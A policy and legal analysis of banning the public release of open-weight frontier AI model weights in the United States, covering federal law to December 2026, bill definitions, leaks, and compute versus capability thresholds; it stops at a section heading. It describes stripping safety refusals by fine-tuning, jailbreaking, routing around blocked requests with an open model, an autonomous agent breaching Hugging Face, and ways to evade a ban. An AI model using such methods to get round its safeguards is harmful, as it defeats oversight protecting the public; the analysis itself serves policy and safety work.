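# Banning the Public Release of Open-Weight Frontier AI Models in the United States: Statutes, Orders and Rules

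## Open-weight models and the state of US law

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights for anyone to download, run and modify. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Together with the model's architecture, which specifies how those numbers are combined, they are enough to run it. American, Chinese and European companies all publish weights. Since 2023 the federal government has been considering whether it should ever stop an American developer from publishing the weights of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. As of early December 2026, the United States has no release ban, meaning a rule that forbids publishing such weights to anyone, at home or abroad.

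### What a downloaded copy allows

A language model's weights are the fixed numbers it uses to calculate an output from an input, such as a question. During training, the developer runs huge numbers of examples through the model and adjusts the weights until the outputs improve, and the final weights are stored in a file. The leading American laboratories have traditionally kept that file private (Vagle, 2026, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*). They run the model on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and get text back. The customer never holds the weights, so the company can monitor the traffic, refuse some requests, close an account or withdraw the model.

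An "open-weight" release provides less than an "open-source" one. Open-source software traditionally comes with everything needed to rebuild it, but most AI developers who publish weights hold back their training data and much of their code. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, argues that the weights nonetheless matter most for governance, because anyone who has them can repurpose the model.

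The fullest official account of what changes when a model's weights become public is *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department. It begins with customisation, but the simplest change is privacy. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on a local or rented machine without sending anything to the developer, which is why hospitals and banks like such models. When an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, in July 2026, the company's staff asked frontier models to help analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff finished the analysis on their own servers with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer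 to China's Open AI Models*. The same privacy protects users with bad intentions, because nobody else sees their requests.

The holder of a copy can also fine-tune it, or continue the training on new data, such as text in a language that the original training covered poorly. This takes far less money, computing power and skill than training a model from scratch, and NTIA expected the difference to grow. Other modifications need no new data. Users can store the weights at lower precision so that they fit on smaller machines, remove some of the weights, or merge several models into one.

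Fine-tuning can also remove refusals. Developers train their models to decline certain requests, such as help with a weapon. The effects of that training are stored in the weights, so anyone who has the weights can remove them with further training. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel's later article, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, reports that Hugging Face hosts thousands of "uncensored" or "abliterated" copies of advanced models, and that hundreds of such copies appeared of gpt-oss, the model OpenAI released in 2025. Özcan and colleagues also cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training by fine-tuning it for something harmless, and standard tests often missed the change.

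Users can also get around the safeguards on closed models, either by "jailbreaking" them with cleverly worded prompts or by fine-tuning them through the APIs of companies that sell that service. But a company that runs the model can screen what customers send and mix safety examples into their fine-tuning data. NTIA found that these countermeasures do not reliably work once the weights are public.

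### Why publication cannot be undone

A developer can delete a model's weights from its own site, and Hugging Face can take down a page, but neither step removes the copies people have already made. Developers have little control even at release. The French company Mistral, for example, published Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users pass pieces of a file to one another and which no single party can switch off. Licence terms do not help much either. Özcan and colleagues cite the example of Meta, whose terms prohibited military use but whose models Chinese military researchers allegedly used anyway.

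After release, the use of a very large model is easier to restrict than that of a model that fits on a laptop, because very large models usually need commercial data centres, and the companies that host them can be asked to take them down. NTIA makes this point but still concludes that a release "cannot feasibly be reversed".

A ban therefore has to take effect before a model is published, because a later fine may deter the next developer but cannot retrieve the weights. Getting evidence in time is harder, since researchers mostly study released models, and proof that a particular model was too dangerous to publish may come only after its release. NTIA's answer was to monitor closed models, whose abilities tend to appear later in open ones, and to measure the delay, which it called the "policymaking runway".

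### Who publishes weights, and how far they trail

The best-known American publishers of open-weight models are Meta and, since 2025, OpenAI, with gpt-oss. Google, Microsoft and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI have also published weights. The main Chinese publishers are Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek and Moonshot AI (Kimi), and the leading European one is Mistral. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face between February 2025 and February 2026, against 36.5% for American models, according to Hugging Face figures quoted by the Manhattan Institute. The institute wants more American open releases and complains that the existing ones are occasional and unpredictable, and that the leading laboratories hold back even their older models. If that is right, a US release ban would at first forbid something those laboratories seldom do.

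The most useful current measure of the gap between open and closed models is from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It puts the best open Chinese models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025, according to the Manhattan Institute's summary. That leaves little time to write a regulation, let alone pass a law, before an open model may match a new closed model's hacking skills.

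The figure covers one field, and the lag may be longer or shorter in others. An older estimate by the research group Epoch AI, which Özcan and colleagues cite, ranged from 5 to 22 months depending on the task. Because the two estimates use different methods, the drop from one to the other doesn't show that the lag is shrinking. The decline within the British series is better evidence that it is.

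### Statutes, regulations and executive orders

The Constitution ranks highest in US federal law, followed by statutes, also called Acts of Congress. A bill becomes a statute when both chambers pass it and the President signs it, or when two thirds of each chamber override his veto, and it then binds the people and companies it covers. A regulation is a rule that an agency such as the Commerce Department writes under a power given to it by statute. It binds the public much as a statute does, but a court can throw out a rule that exceeds that power. An executive order is an instruction from the President to the agencies he directs. He needs authority for it from the Constitution or a statute, which is why the 2023 order on AI opens by citing "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" (*Executive Order 14110*, Federal Register, 2023). An order can tell the Commerce Department to study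 open weights, but to forbid a private company to publish them, the President would have to point to a law that already gives him or an agency that power. A new President can cancel a predecessor's order with a signature, while an agency usually has to go through a new rulemaking to repeal a regulation, and only Congress can repeal a statute.

In December 2025, President Trump ordered several agencies to identify and challenge state AI laws he considered onerous, but the order did not repeal those laws. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that "an executive order can't block states".

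### Federal policy from 2023 to 2025

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Section 4.6 directed the Secretary of Commerce to consult the public on the risks, benefits and possible regulation of "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights, and to report back. It did not restrict these models. The order defined dual-use foundation models as those trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that perform well at tasks posing a serious security risk or could easily be modified to do so. Its examples included helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and automating powerful cyberattacks. The department's NTIA requested comments in February 2024, received 332, and published its report on July 30.

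One of the three policies NTIA compared was restricting publication, through measures ranging from outright prohibition through export controls and licences to staged release, in which access widens step by step. NTIA noted that restrictions could keep some dangerous tools from malicious users and slow countries of concern that build on American models. But they would also make advanced AI harder for outsiders to inspect, hamper safety research and perhaps push investment and talent abroad, with little gain if other countries kept publishing. Some commenters also argued that the First Amendment protects the sharing of weights.

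Alternatively, the government could monitor models, compare the evidence it collects with thresholds set in advance, and act when a model or class of models crosses them. That gives the government more time and allows a narrower response, but it costs public money, burdens companies and may force them to disclose sensitive information. The last policy was to leave openness alone or promote it with subsidies and procurement rules. This would burden developers least, but officials would know less about the risks, and the policy might increase those risks.

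NTIA chose to monitor open-weight models and left open the option of restricting them later, mainly because it judged the evidence too thin to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It applied a demanding standard of marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what is already possible. A risk counted only if it was greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from search engines or smaller models, and greater than the risk from open models already in circulation. NTIA also argued that a ban would cut off much of the research needed to judge whether it was justified.

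Supporters and opponents of a ban can both quote this report, so its date matters. In July 2024, NTIA found that no existing model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did, but it expected that later models might be different. The fact sheet that NTIA (2024) issued with the report limited the advice against restrictions to "currently available systems". The report is therefore weak support for leaving every 2026 model unrestricted. It doesn't support banning one either, since NTIA wanted significant evidence of risk before any such step and admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks. NTIA left the legal basis for restrictions mostly open, saying they might rest on existing statutes, such as those on export control, or on new action by Congress.

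In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had commissioned NTIA's report. The revocation ended the order's safety standards and reporting requirements for developers of advanced models. It lifted no restriction on open weights, because the report had never had legal force.

Six months later the new administration took a more favourable position on open models. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published on July 23, has a passage headed "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI". Its arguments are mostly economic: startups can use open models without depending on a single supplier, businesses and agencies can keep sensitive data in-house, and academic researchers need the weights for rigorous experiments. It also argues that open models could become world standards, so America should have leading ones. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing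 despite China concerns* (2025) called this support unexpected, because some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge Americans shared. The plan sets nonbinding policy goals, as the law firm McDermott notes in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*, and a later White House can drop them without asking Congress.

### The law in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no federal statute, regulation or executive order generally prohibits American developers from publishing the weights of their own models. Özcan and colleagues found no enforceable federal framework specific to open-weight models in July 2025, and the federal interventions of 2026 have not created one. The executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release, which still did not cover open models in August, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump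 Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). Also in June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control letter about models that the company ran on its own servers, and it withdrew the controls by the end of the month.

In September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). That month Congress was also advancing a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, 2026, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI*). By December 1 Representative Lori Trahan was still rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on frontier AI, and the AI provisions that lawmakers hoped to attach to the year-end defence bill concerned chip exports (Lau, Frame et al., 2026, *November 2026 US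 Tech Policy Roundup*). Democrats won both chambers in November, and any bill that has not passed when the new Congress convenes in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported on December 2 that the Business Software Alliance had asked lawmakers to keep such models available.

For now, developers decide whether to release their models' weights. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of gpt-oss for more safety tests, in which its staff fine-tuned the model to carry out malicious tasks. They concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than models already available, and the company released it. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks. Özcan and colleagues point out that neither company presented a comparable evaluation. Federal law did not require OpenAI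 to run its tests, and it would not have stopped the release if the results had been worse.

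## Defining the act to be prohibited

"Releasing" a model can mean several acts. A developer can post the weights for anyone to download, or send them only to chosen customers and researchers. Other people can host the file, link to it, mirror it on another site or publish a modified version. A developer can also keep the weights private but publish the code and data needed to retrain the model. A ban has to name the acts it forbids, and because the developer controls only some of these acts, that choice largely determines who can break the law.

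### "Widely available" and "deploy"

Executive Order 14110 commissioned a study of models with "widely available" weights. The phrase was adequate for a study but would work poorly in a prohibition, because it describes the status of the weights without specifying who made them available. Weights on a public website clearly qualify, but weights that 500 companies hold under contract might or might not. If a thief posted a developer's weights online, the model would be "widely available" even though the developer had not released it.

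The bills before Congress use the verb "deploy". The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the House bill that Trahan is rewriting, defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". This covers posting weights, since anyone who downloads them can do all four, and selling API access, since the customer uses the model. The bill specifically mentions publishing weights only once, when it lists "releasing a model weight" among the changes to a deployed model that can call for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists three sponsors from each party. The revisions that Lau and colleagues describe concern state laws, incident reports and AI systems that help build their successors, and do not change the term "deploy".

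An earlier discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, uses almost the same verb as the July bill but defines an AI model as "the set of parameter values or weights" behind the model's calculations, so posting the weights clearly makes the model available. The July bill takes its definition from a 2020 statute. Under that definition, a developer might argue that a file of weights alone is not yet a "model", though it is hard to see how a third party could copy or modify a model without its weights.

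Under the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a developer deploys an advanced system when it releases, sells or otherwise provides access to it "outside the custody of the developer", including by releasing an "open-source" system. The bill does not define "open-source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, has published one for AI that covers code and data as well as weights, as Özcan and colleagues note, and most open-weight models would not meet it. The bill should still cover their release, because it lists "open-source" systems only as an example, and posting weights provides access outside the developer's custody.

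A drafter cannot turn any of these definitions into a release ban by putting "no person may deploy" in front of it, because that would also outlaw ordinary chatbots. The definitions were written for reporting duties, emergency orders and a compulsory testing programme, where breadth does less harm. The word "release" is also too broad, since companies use it for the launch of closed models. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a draft, first reported by Politico in October 2026, that would let the government block a model's "release or use" if it posed a grave and imminent risk. That phrase would cover posting weights, but also launching or using a closed model.

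A bill might also ban the release of open weights without mentioning them. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Developers cannot do this to copies on other people's machines. Unless the bill exempts open weights, this requirement could amount to a ban on releasing them.

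### Public posting and private sharing

A developer that posts weights on its own page is also the uploader, and its act is deliberate. It might honestly be mistaken only about whether the model was over the legal threshold. The developer has records of the computing power it used, but it may miss a dangerous ability that someone else finds later.

How much this mistake should matter depends on the state of mind the law requires. Under strict liability, the act alone is enough to establish a violation. Recklessness means a person saw a serious risk and ignored it, and a willful violation usually requires knowledge that the conduct was unlawful. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill sets a fine of at least $1 million a day without requiring proof of any state of mind. The FRONTIER Act takes the same approach to civil penalties for breaking an emergency order but reserves prison for willful violations.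 A third bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would allow prison terms of up to 20 years for reckless violations, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

Private sharing is harder to define. A ban on making weights available "to the public" might not cover a company that sends them to 5,000 paying customers under a weak contract. Banning transfers to any "third party" would close that gap, but it would also stop a developer from supplying a single hospital that wants to run a model on its own servers. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill also does not specify whether weights on a rented server are still in the developer's "custody", although developers often run closed models in other companies' data centres.

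A drafter could allow a developer to share weights only with named recipients who accept written security duties and promise not to pass the weights on. These conditions would follow the risk more closely than a limit on the number of recipients, because 20 careless recipients are more dangerous than 200 careful ones. The developer would be liable for sharing outside these conditions, and a recipient for knowingly breaking its promise.

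### Hosts, mirrors and links

Most people who spread a model file after its public release did not make it. The Hawley-Blumenthal prohibition begins "No person may deploy", but under the bill's definition only a developer can "deploy". A developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies the system. This doesn't include a website that stores the file or a stranger who copies it.

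An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would reach somewhat further. The bill would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone else who has "actual notice" of the order and acts in concert with them. If Hugging Face kept a developer's page online after receiving the order, the government could plausibly argue that it was acting in concert with the developer. The order would probably not bind a hobbyist who mirrored the weights on his own initiative.

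The Sanders-Casar bill appears to be the broadest. Tom's Guide reports that it would prohibit "developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing" the systems it bans, and that its criminal penalties extend to people with no tie to the company. "Distributing" would cover a mirror site, and "acquiring" would cover anyone who downloads the file, including a researcher studying its dangers.

Strict liability would be a poor fit for hosts. Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face in July 2025, and anyone can upload a forbidden model under a false name. A host can't tell from the file alone how much computing power was used in training. A more workable rule would make a host liable for leaving up a specific file it knows is unlawful, usually because an agency has told it. The drawback is that users can make many copies before the notice arrives. Congress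 would also have to address Section 230, the 1996 provision that protects websites from most civil liability for what their users post, though not from federal criminal law.

Links need an even narrower rule, because a newspaper reporting a leak or a security researcher warning others might link to the page. The law could require proof that the person knew the weights were unlawful and posted the link to help others obtain them. BitTorrent complicates this because a user needs only a short link to find the file. Since downloaders also upload, a ban on "making weights available" could classify all of them as distributors.

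### Modified copies and the means to retrain

If a ban covered only the developer's exact file, anyone could alter a few numbers and publish the result. To prevent this, an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act also covers versions that someone has fine-tuned, pruned, merged with another model or stored at lower precision, unless the Commerce Secretary decides otherwise. The same default applies to later models trained "in substantial part" on the original's outputs, weights or internal representations.

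That last extension is meant to stop distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate an old one. But a small model that learned to summarise contracts from a frontier model's answers also counts as "derived" from it, even if it cannot do anything dangerous. A drafter could exempt such models unless they reproduce the ability that put the original over the threshold, but someone would then have to test them.

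It is less clear whether a person who modifies a model counts as its developer. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill includes anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system, which covers someone who fine-tunes it heavily but perhaps not someone who only compresses the file. The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained a frontier model, and it adds the computing power of the original training run to that of later fine-tuning. This could mean that a small company that briefly fine-tunes a frontier model has trained a frontier model of its own, or that only the company that paid for the original run is the developer. The June draft would have exempted the small company under either reading, because it covered only developers with more than $50 million in annual revenue. The July bill applies revenue tests only to its "large" and "very large" developers.

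People who modify models also know less about them than the original developers. Someone who merges several models from Hugging Face may not know that one of them derives from a banned model. Requiring knowledge or recklessness would protect that person but still cover someone who strips the safeguards from a model he knows is banned. The original developer might also be responsible. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' summary by Sanders and Casar, extends the ban to a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the forbidden capabilities, so a developer could not defend a release by showing that the unmodified model was harmless.

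None of these definitions would stop a developer from publishing its training code and data while withholding the weights. The June draft equates a model with its weights, and the Hawley-Blumenthal definition covers only systems already trained with enough computing power. This gap is limited in practice because anyone with the code and data would still need the computing power to train the model, which rival laboratories and governments can pay for but hobbyists cannot. A ban on publishing the code and data would also restrict research papers and ordinary software, and it would face stronger First Amendment objections.

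A developer could get around a narrow definition of release by posting an encrypted copy of the weights and revealing the key later, or by publishing only the differences between its new model and an older public one. To prevent this, the law could forbid publishing the weights or any material from which a recipient can readily reconstruct them. It would need to set a limit on "readily", such as a small fraction of the computation used to train the original model.

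### Exceptions

Outside researchers need access to test a model, and the FRONTIER Act allows for this. Making a model available "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it is not deployment. The June draft exempted access "for the development or assessment" of the model. Without the word "primary", a developer could more easily have claimed the exemption for access that served mainly commercial ends. Both versions cover a university team that looks for security flaws in the model, but not a chemistry department that wants to use it for chemistry. Neither version limits the number of testers, so a developer could post the weights publicly as a "research preview" and claim that its main purpose was evaluation. Requiring named recipients and security terms would prevent this.

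The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has no exemption for research or testing. This omission does limited harm in the bill as written, because a developer that takes part in the government's testing programme may deploy its model. In an outright ban, the same omission would stop developers from sending weights to the outside experts best placed to find a model's faults.

A ban needs a separate clause for government use. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill lets the Energy Secretary demand a developer's weights. Read literally, handing them over would provide access outside the developer's custody, so a ban with the same definition would forbid a transfer that the bill's programme required. The FRONTIER Act lets a developer postpone its public report when it deploys a model in confidence for security reasons, provided that the Commerce Department gets the report in time. This exception only delays publication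 of the report, and the transfer still counts as deployment. To let the Pentagon or a national laboratory hold weights that nobody may publish, a drafter should exempt the transfer itself but ban the recipient from passing the weights on.

The simplest way to handle weights already in circulation is to exempt any model that was lawfully public when the ban took effect, much as the export rules exclude most published software. Without the word "lawfully", one leak would free everyone else to copy the file. The exemption should cover the old weights but leave a much more capable new version subject to the ordinary rules. Foreign releases after the ban takes effect are harder to handle, because a Chinese company that posts weights in China has probably broken no American law. If Congress treats its model as lawfully public, Americans may mirror it while an American company may not publish an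 equally capable one. Otherwise, a US user could break the law by sharing a file that the rest of the world can download.

The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can get from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer could not use that exclusion by showing that another open model gives the same answers, although NTIA's marginal-risk test allowed that comparison.

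Congress might also permit release after a waiting period. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposal to require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the evaluation missed its deadline. The institute objects that such a rule would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. This weakness is worse for open weights, because nobody can recall them if a late test goes badly. The law should therefore state whether a developer may release a model if the agency has not responded by the deadline, or must keep waiting.

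### A leak from one of 200 laboratories

Suppose a company sends the weights of a covered model to 200 vetted laboratories so they can test it for dangerous abilities. Each laboratory signs a contract not to share the weights. After 100 days, an employee of one laboratory posts them on BitTorrent.

Under the definition in the FRONTIER Act, the company has not deployed the model, because it shared the weights primarily for evaluation. It also has not made them available to the people who now download them. The leak is probably a "critical safety incident", a term that includes the unauthorised exfiltration of weights, and the company must report it within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that the June draft, unlike state laws, required reporting even without actual harm, and the July bill keeps that rule for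 stolen weights.

If the laboratories had instead wanted the model to design drugs, the company would have deployed it on the first day under the bill's definition, because drug design is use rather than evaluation. The bill would then require a public report, but under a ban with the same definition, the company would have broken the law 100 days before the leak.

Under the Hawley-Blumenthal definition, the company deploys the model when the first copy leaves its custody, whatever the laboratories' purpose. If it has not joined the testing programme, and each day of access counts as a violation, it owes at least $100 million by the day of the leak. The vetting and the contracts do not reduce that sum, and the leak is not a new offence.

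Neither definition covers the laboratory employee who posted the file. The laboratory did not train the model, does not own it and has not substantially modified it. The employee may have breached a contract or violated trade-secret law, but he has not "deployed" anything. A ban on knowingly making weights available to the public would apply to him but not to the company that shared the weights with the laboratory, even if the company had chosen its laboratories carelessly. To hold the company responsible as well, Congress would have to add a separate duty for companies to take reasonable care of the weights they share.

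## Setting the threshold by training compute or by capability

A ban also has to specify which models it covers. Most laws and bills on frontier AI do this by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOPs) used to train a model. Developers can estimate the total before training begins, and an inspector can check it against their records. But compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Congress could instead require tests of the finished model for dangerous abilities, which would assess the danger more directly but take longer and give developers more to dispute.

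### Counting operations

The usual estimate for a language model is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. To process a token, the model performs about two operations for each weight it uses, a multiplication and an addition. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about four more operations per weight. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches the figure Meta reported.

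The word "active" makes a large difference for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, or "experts". A dense model uses all its weights for every token.

Suppose two developers each train a model with 1.05 trillion parameters on 30 trillion tokens, an assumed but realistic token count for a large model in 2026. If the first model is dense, its training takes 6 × (1.05 × 10^12) × (3 × 10^13), or about 1.9 × 10^26 operations. That exceeds 10^26, the threshold in most American laws and bills. If the second model uses only 49 billion parameters per token, its training takes about 8.8 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the threshold. A ban at 10^26 would forbid publishing the first model and allow the second, although both have the same number of weights.

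Some of the leading open models resemble the second case. Mistral (2026) lists 1.05 trillion parameters for Mistral Large 4, of which 52 billion are active. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens. That implies at least 9.4 × 10^24 operations. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is trained to repeat what worked, would add to this, but it would have to use more than nine times the compute of the original run to bring the total to 10^26. Yet *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo by Sexton (2026) for the think tank Third Way, lists DeepSeek V4 among the seven frontier models of May 2026.

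### Where 10^26 came from

In October 2023, Executive Order 14110 described dual-use models in general terms and also set a temporary test for its reporting rules, to apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own. The test covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the most capable models of the period had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, so a model above the 10^26 threshold would have been unprecedented.

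The 10^26 threshold would therefore first cover the next generation of models. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, finds no strong technical basis for it and names Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first model to cross it. By then, California's legislature had used the threshold in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and the Commerce Department had used it in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 for an export control on unpublished weights. California used it again in SB 53, which became law, and New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act have the same threshold.

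The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 training operations. A model above that threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Clark (2024) predicted in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that the EU threshold would cover more companies than European regulators expected. By June 2025 at least 30 models had crossed it, according to Epoch AI estimates cited by Sexton, while only a handful had passed the American threshold of 10^26. Epoch projects that more than 200 models will be above the American threshold by 2030.

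Many of those 200 will be ordinary by 2030 standards. The threshold also already misses models that were exceptional when they came out. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites Epoch's estimate that GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, took 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train.

### Why a fixed compute line weakens

Developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability, because their algorithms and training data improve. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations. At the slowest rate, developers could reproduce it with 8.8 × 10^24 operations, the compute used for the sparse model above, in a little over two years. At the fastest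 rate, they could do so in about seven months. Because the range is so wide, Congress could not sensibly write a schedule of yearly reductions in the threshold into a statute.

Open models already match or beat older models with less training compute. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations by Epoch's estimate. DeepSeek-V3, an open model from December 2024 that beats the original GPT-4 on standard tests, took 3.3 × 10^24, less than a sixth as many. In September 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reported that a model with at most 16 billion active parameters performed on par with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 49 billion. If the two trained on equal amounts of data, the newer one took about a third of the compute. DeepSeek ran this comparison itself, on the models before their final training, so it is weaker evidence than an outside measurement.

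A developer can also stay below the compute threshold through distillation, because the FRONTIER Act does not count the original model's training compute toward the distilled model's total. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but the state legislature removed that provision in March 2026, along with a minimum training cost, to match California's wording.

Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Mistral says that three more weeks of reinforcement learning raised Mistral Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, from 28% to 41%. SB 1047 would have covered a fine-tuned version of a large model only if the fine-tuning itself took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Typical fine-tuning of a model at the 10^26-operation threshold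 would have taken less than 10^24 operations, far below that limit.

A model can also do better if it uses more compute on each answer, by reasoning at length or making many attempts and choosing the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that this could give a model trained with 10^24 operations a capability that otherwise needs 10^26 training operations. The paper found no threshold law that counts the compute used to produce answers. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including this compute in any measure of performance. A developer can do so for a model on its own servers, where it can limit how long the model runs. After an open release, each user decides how much compute to use, so the developer can't know the amount in advance.

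Lawmakers could amend the definition to close loopholes. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) proposes a lower US threshold of 5 × 10^25 operations for models made by expanding a smaller trained model, a method that saves 20 to 76% of the compute. Each such amendment closes one gap but adds a fact that the developer must establish and the government must prove.

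Congress could also let an agency change the threshold. The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it, even though the official would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are mostly a reason to lower it. The official would have to review the threshold at least every two years, and a change could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes this rulemaking power as narrow. A threshold that can only rise protects smaller companies from new paperwork under a reporting law, but in a release ban it would leave the agency unable to respond as dangerous models became cheaper to train.

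### What a capability test has to specify

A law with a capability threshold would forbid publishing a model that reaches a set level of skill at dangerous tasks. Most proposals, like the developers' own policies, begin with biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rated a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help people with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. A model was rated "High" in cybersecurity if it could automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of serious flaws.

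These thresholds describe a harm in words, and OpenAI's staff decide which results meet them. That works when a company is deciding about its own product, but a law that binds every developer needs named tests and a score.

Cyber skills are easier to test because an examiner can put the model in a simulated network and see whether it breaks in. The UK AI Security Institute's 2026 comparison shows that a government body can measure open models against closed ones over time. The comparison measures the gap between models, so Congress or an agency would still have to decide what level of skill should trigger a ban.

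Biological capability is harder to test. Exam questions about laboratory problems are cheap to run but measure only what the model knows. To find out whether it helps novices do laboratory work, researchers have to give one group the model and another ordinary sources, then compare their results. Such a trial can take months, and for safety the participants have to work with a harmless substitute for the real pathogen.

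A capability threshold can also ban one model and allow another with more active parameters. The testing company Artificial Analysis has a cyber index that measures how well a model finds software flaws, proves they are real and repairs them. According to Mistral, Mistral Large 4 scored 51%, Moonshot's Kimi K3 41% and an updated DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 57%. A ban set at 55% on that index would forbid the DeepSeek model, which has at most 16 billion active parameters, and allow the Mistral model, which has 52 billion. It would also penalise skill at repairing flaws, which defenders need.

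The test has to measure what a user could do with the weights after removing the safeguards. Mistral reports that its model refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, but a downloader can train those refusals away, so they should count for little under a ban. Examiners should fine-tune the model themselves, as OpenAI's staff did with gpt-oss, and give it the tools and running time that a determined user could afford. The law or regulation should fix a budget for this work, perhaps as a share of the original training compute. Otherwise the result will depend on how skilled and well funded the examiners are. They also need to test the final version, because testing only the preview of Mistral Large 4 would have missed the gains from its last three weeks of training.

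Developers could run the tests themselves, but they have an interest in the result. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. The Manhattan Institute proposes that open models pass independent risk evaluations before release. The FRONTIER Act would license private assessors, and each applicant would propose its own benchmarks and methods. Letting assessors choose their methods is reasonable when they review a company's safety practices, but in a ban it would let a developer look for the assessor with the easiest test. The government should therefore set the test and the limit, even if private laboratories run the tests.

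The rule must also specify what happens when test results are inconclusive. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 without establishing that the model had crossed the company's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, because it could not rule that out. If a ban followed the same principle, the government could block a model's release because the tests were inconclusive. If the ban instead required proof that a model had crossed the threshold, dangerous models would sometimes be released, and nobody could recall them.

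### When tests stop working

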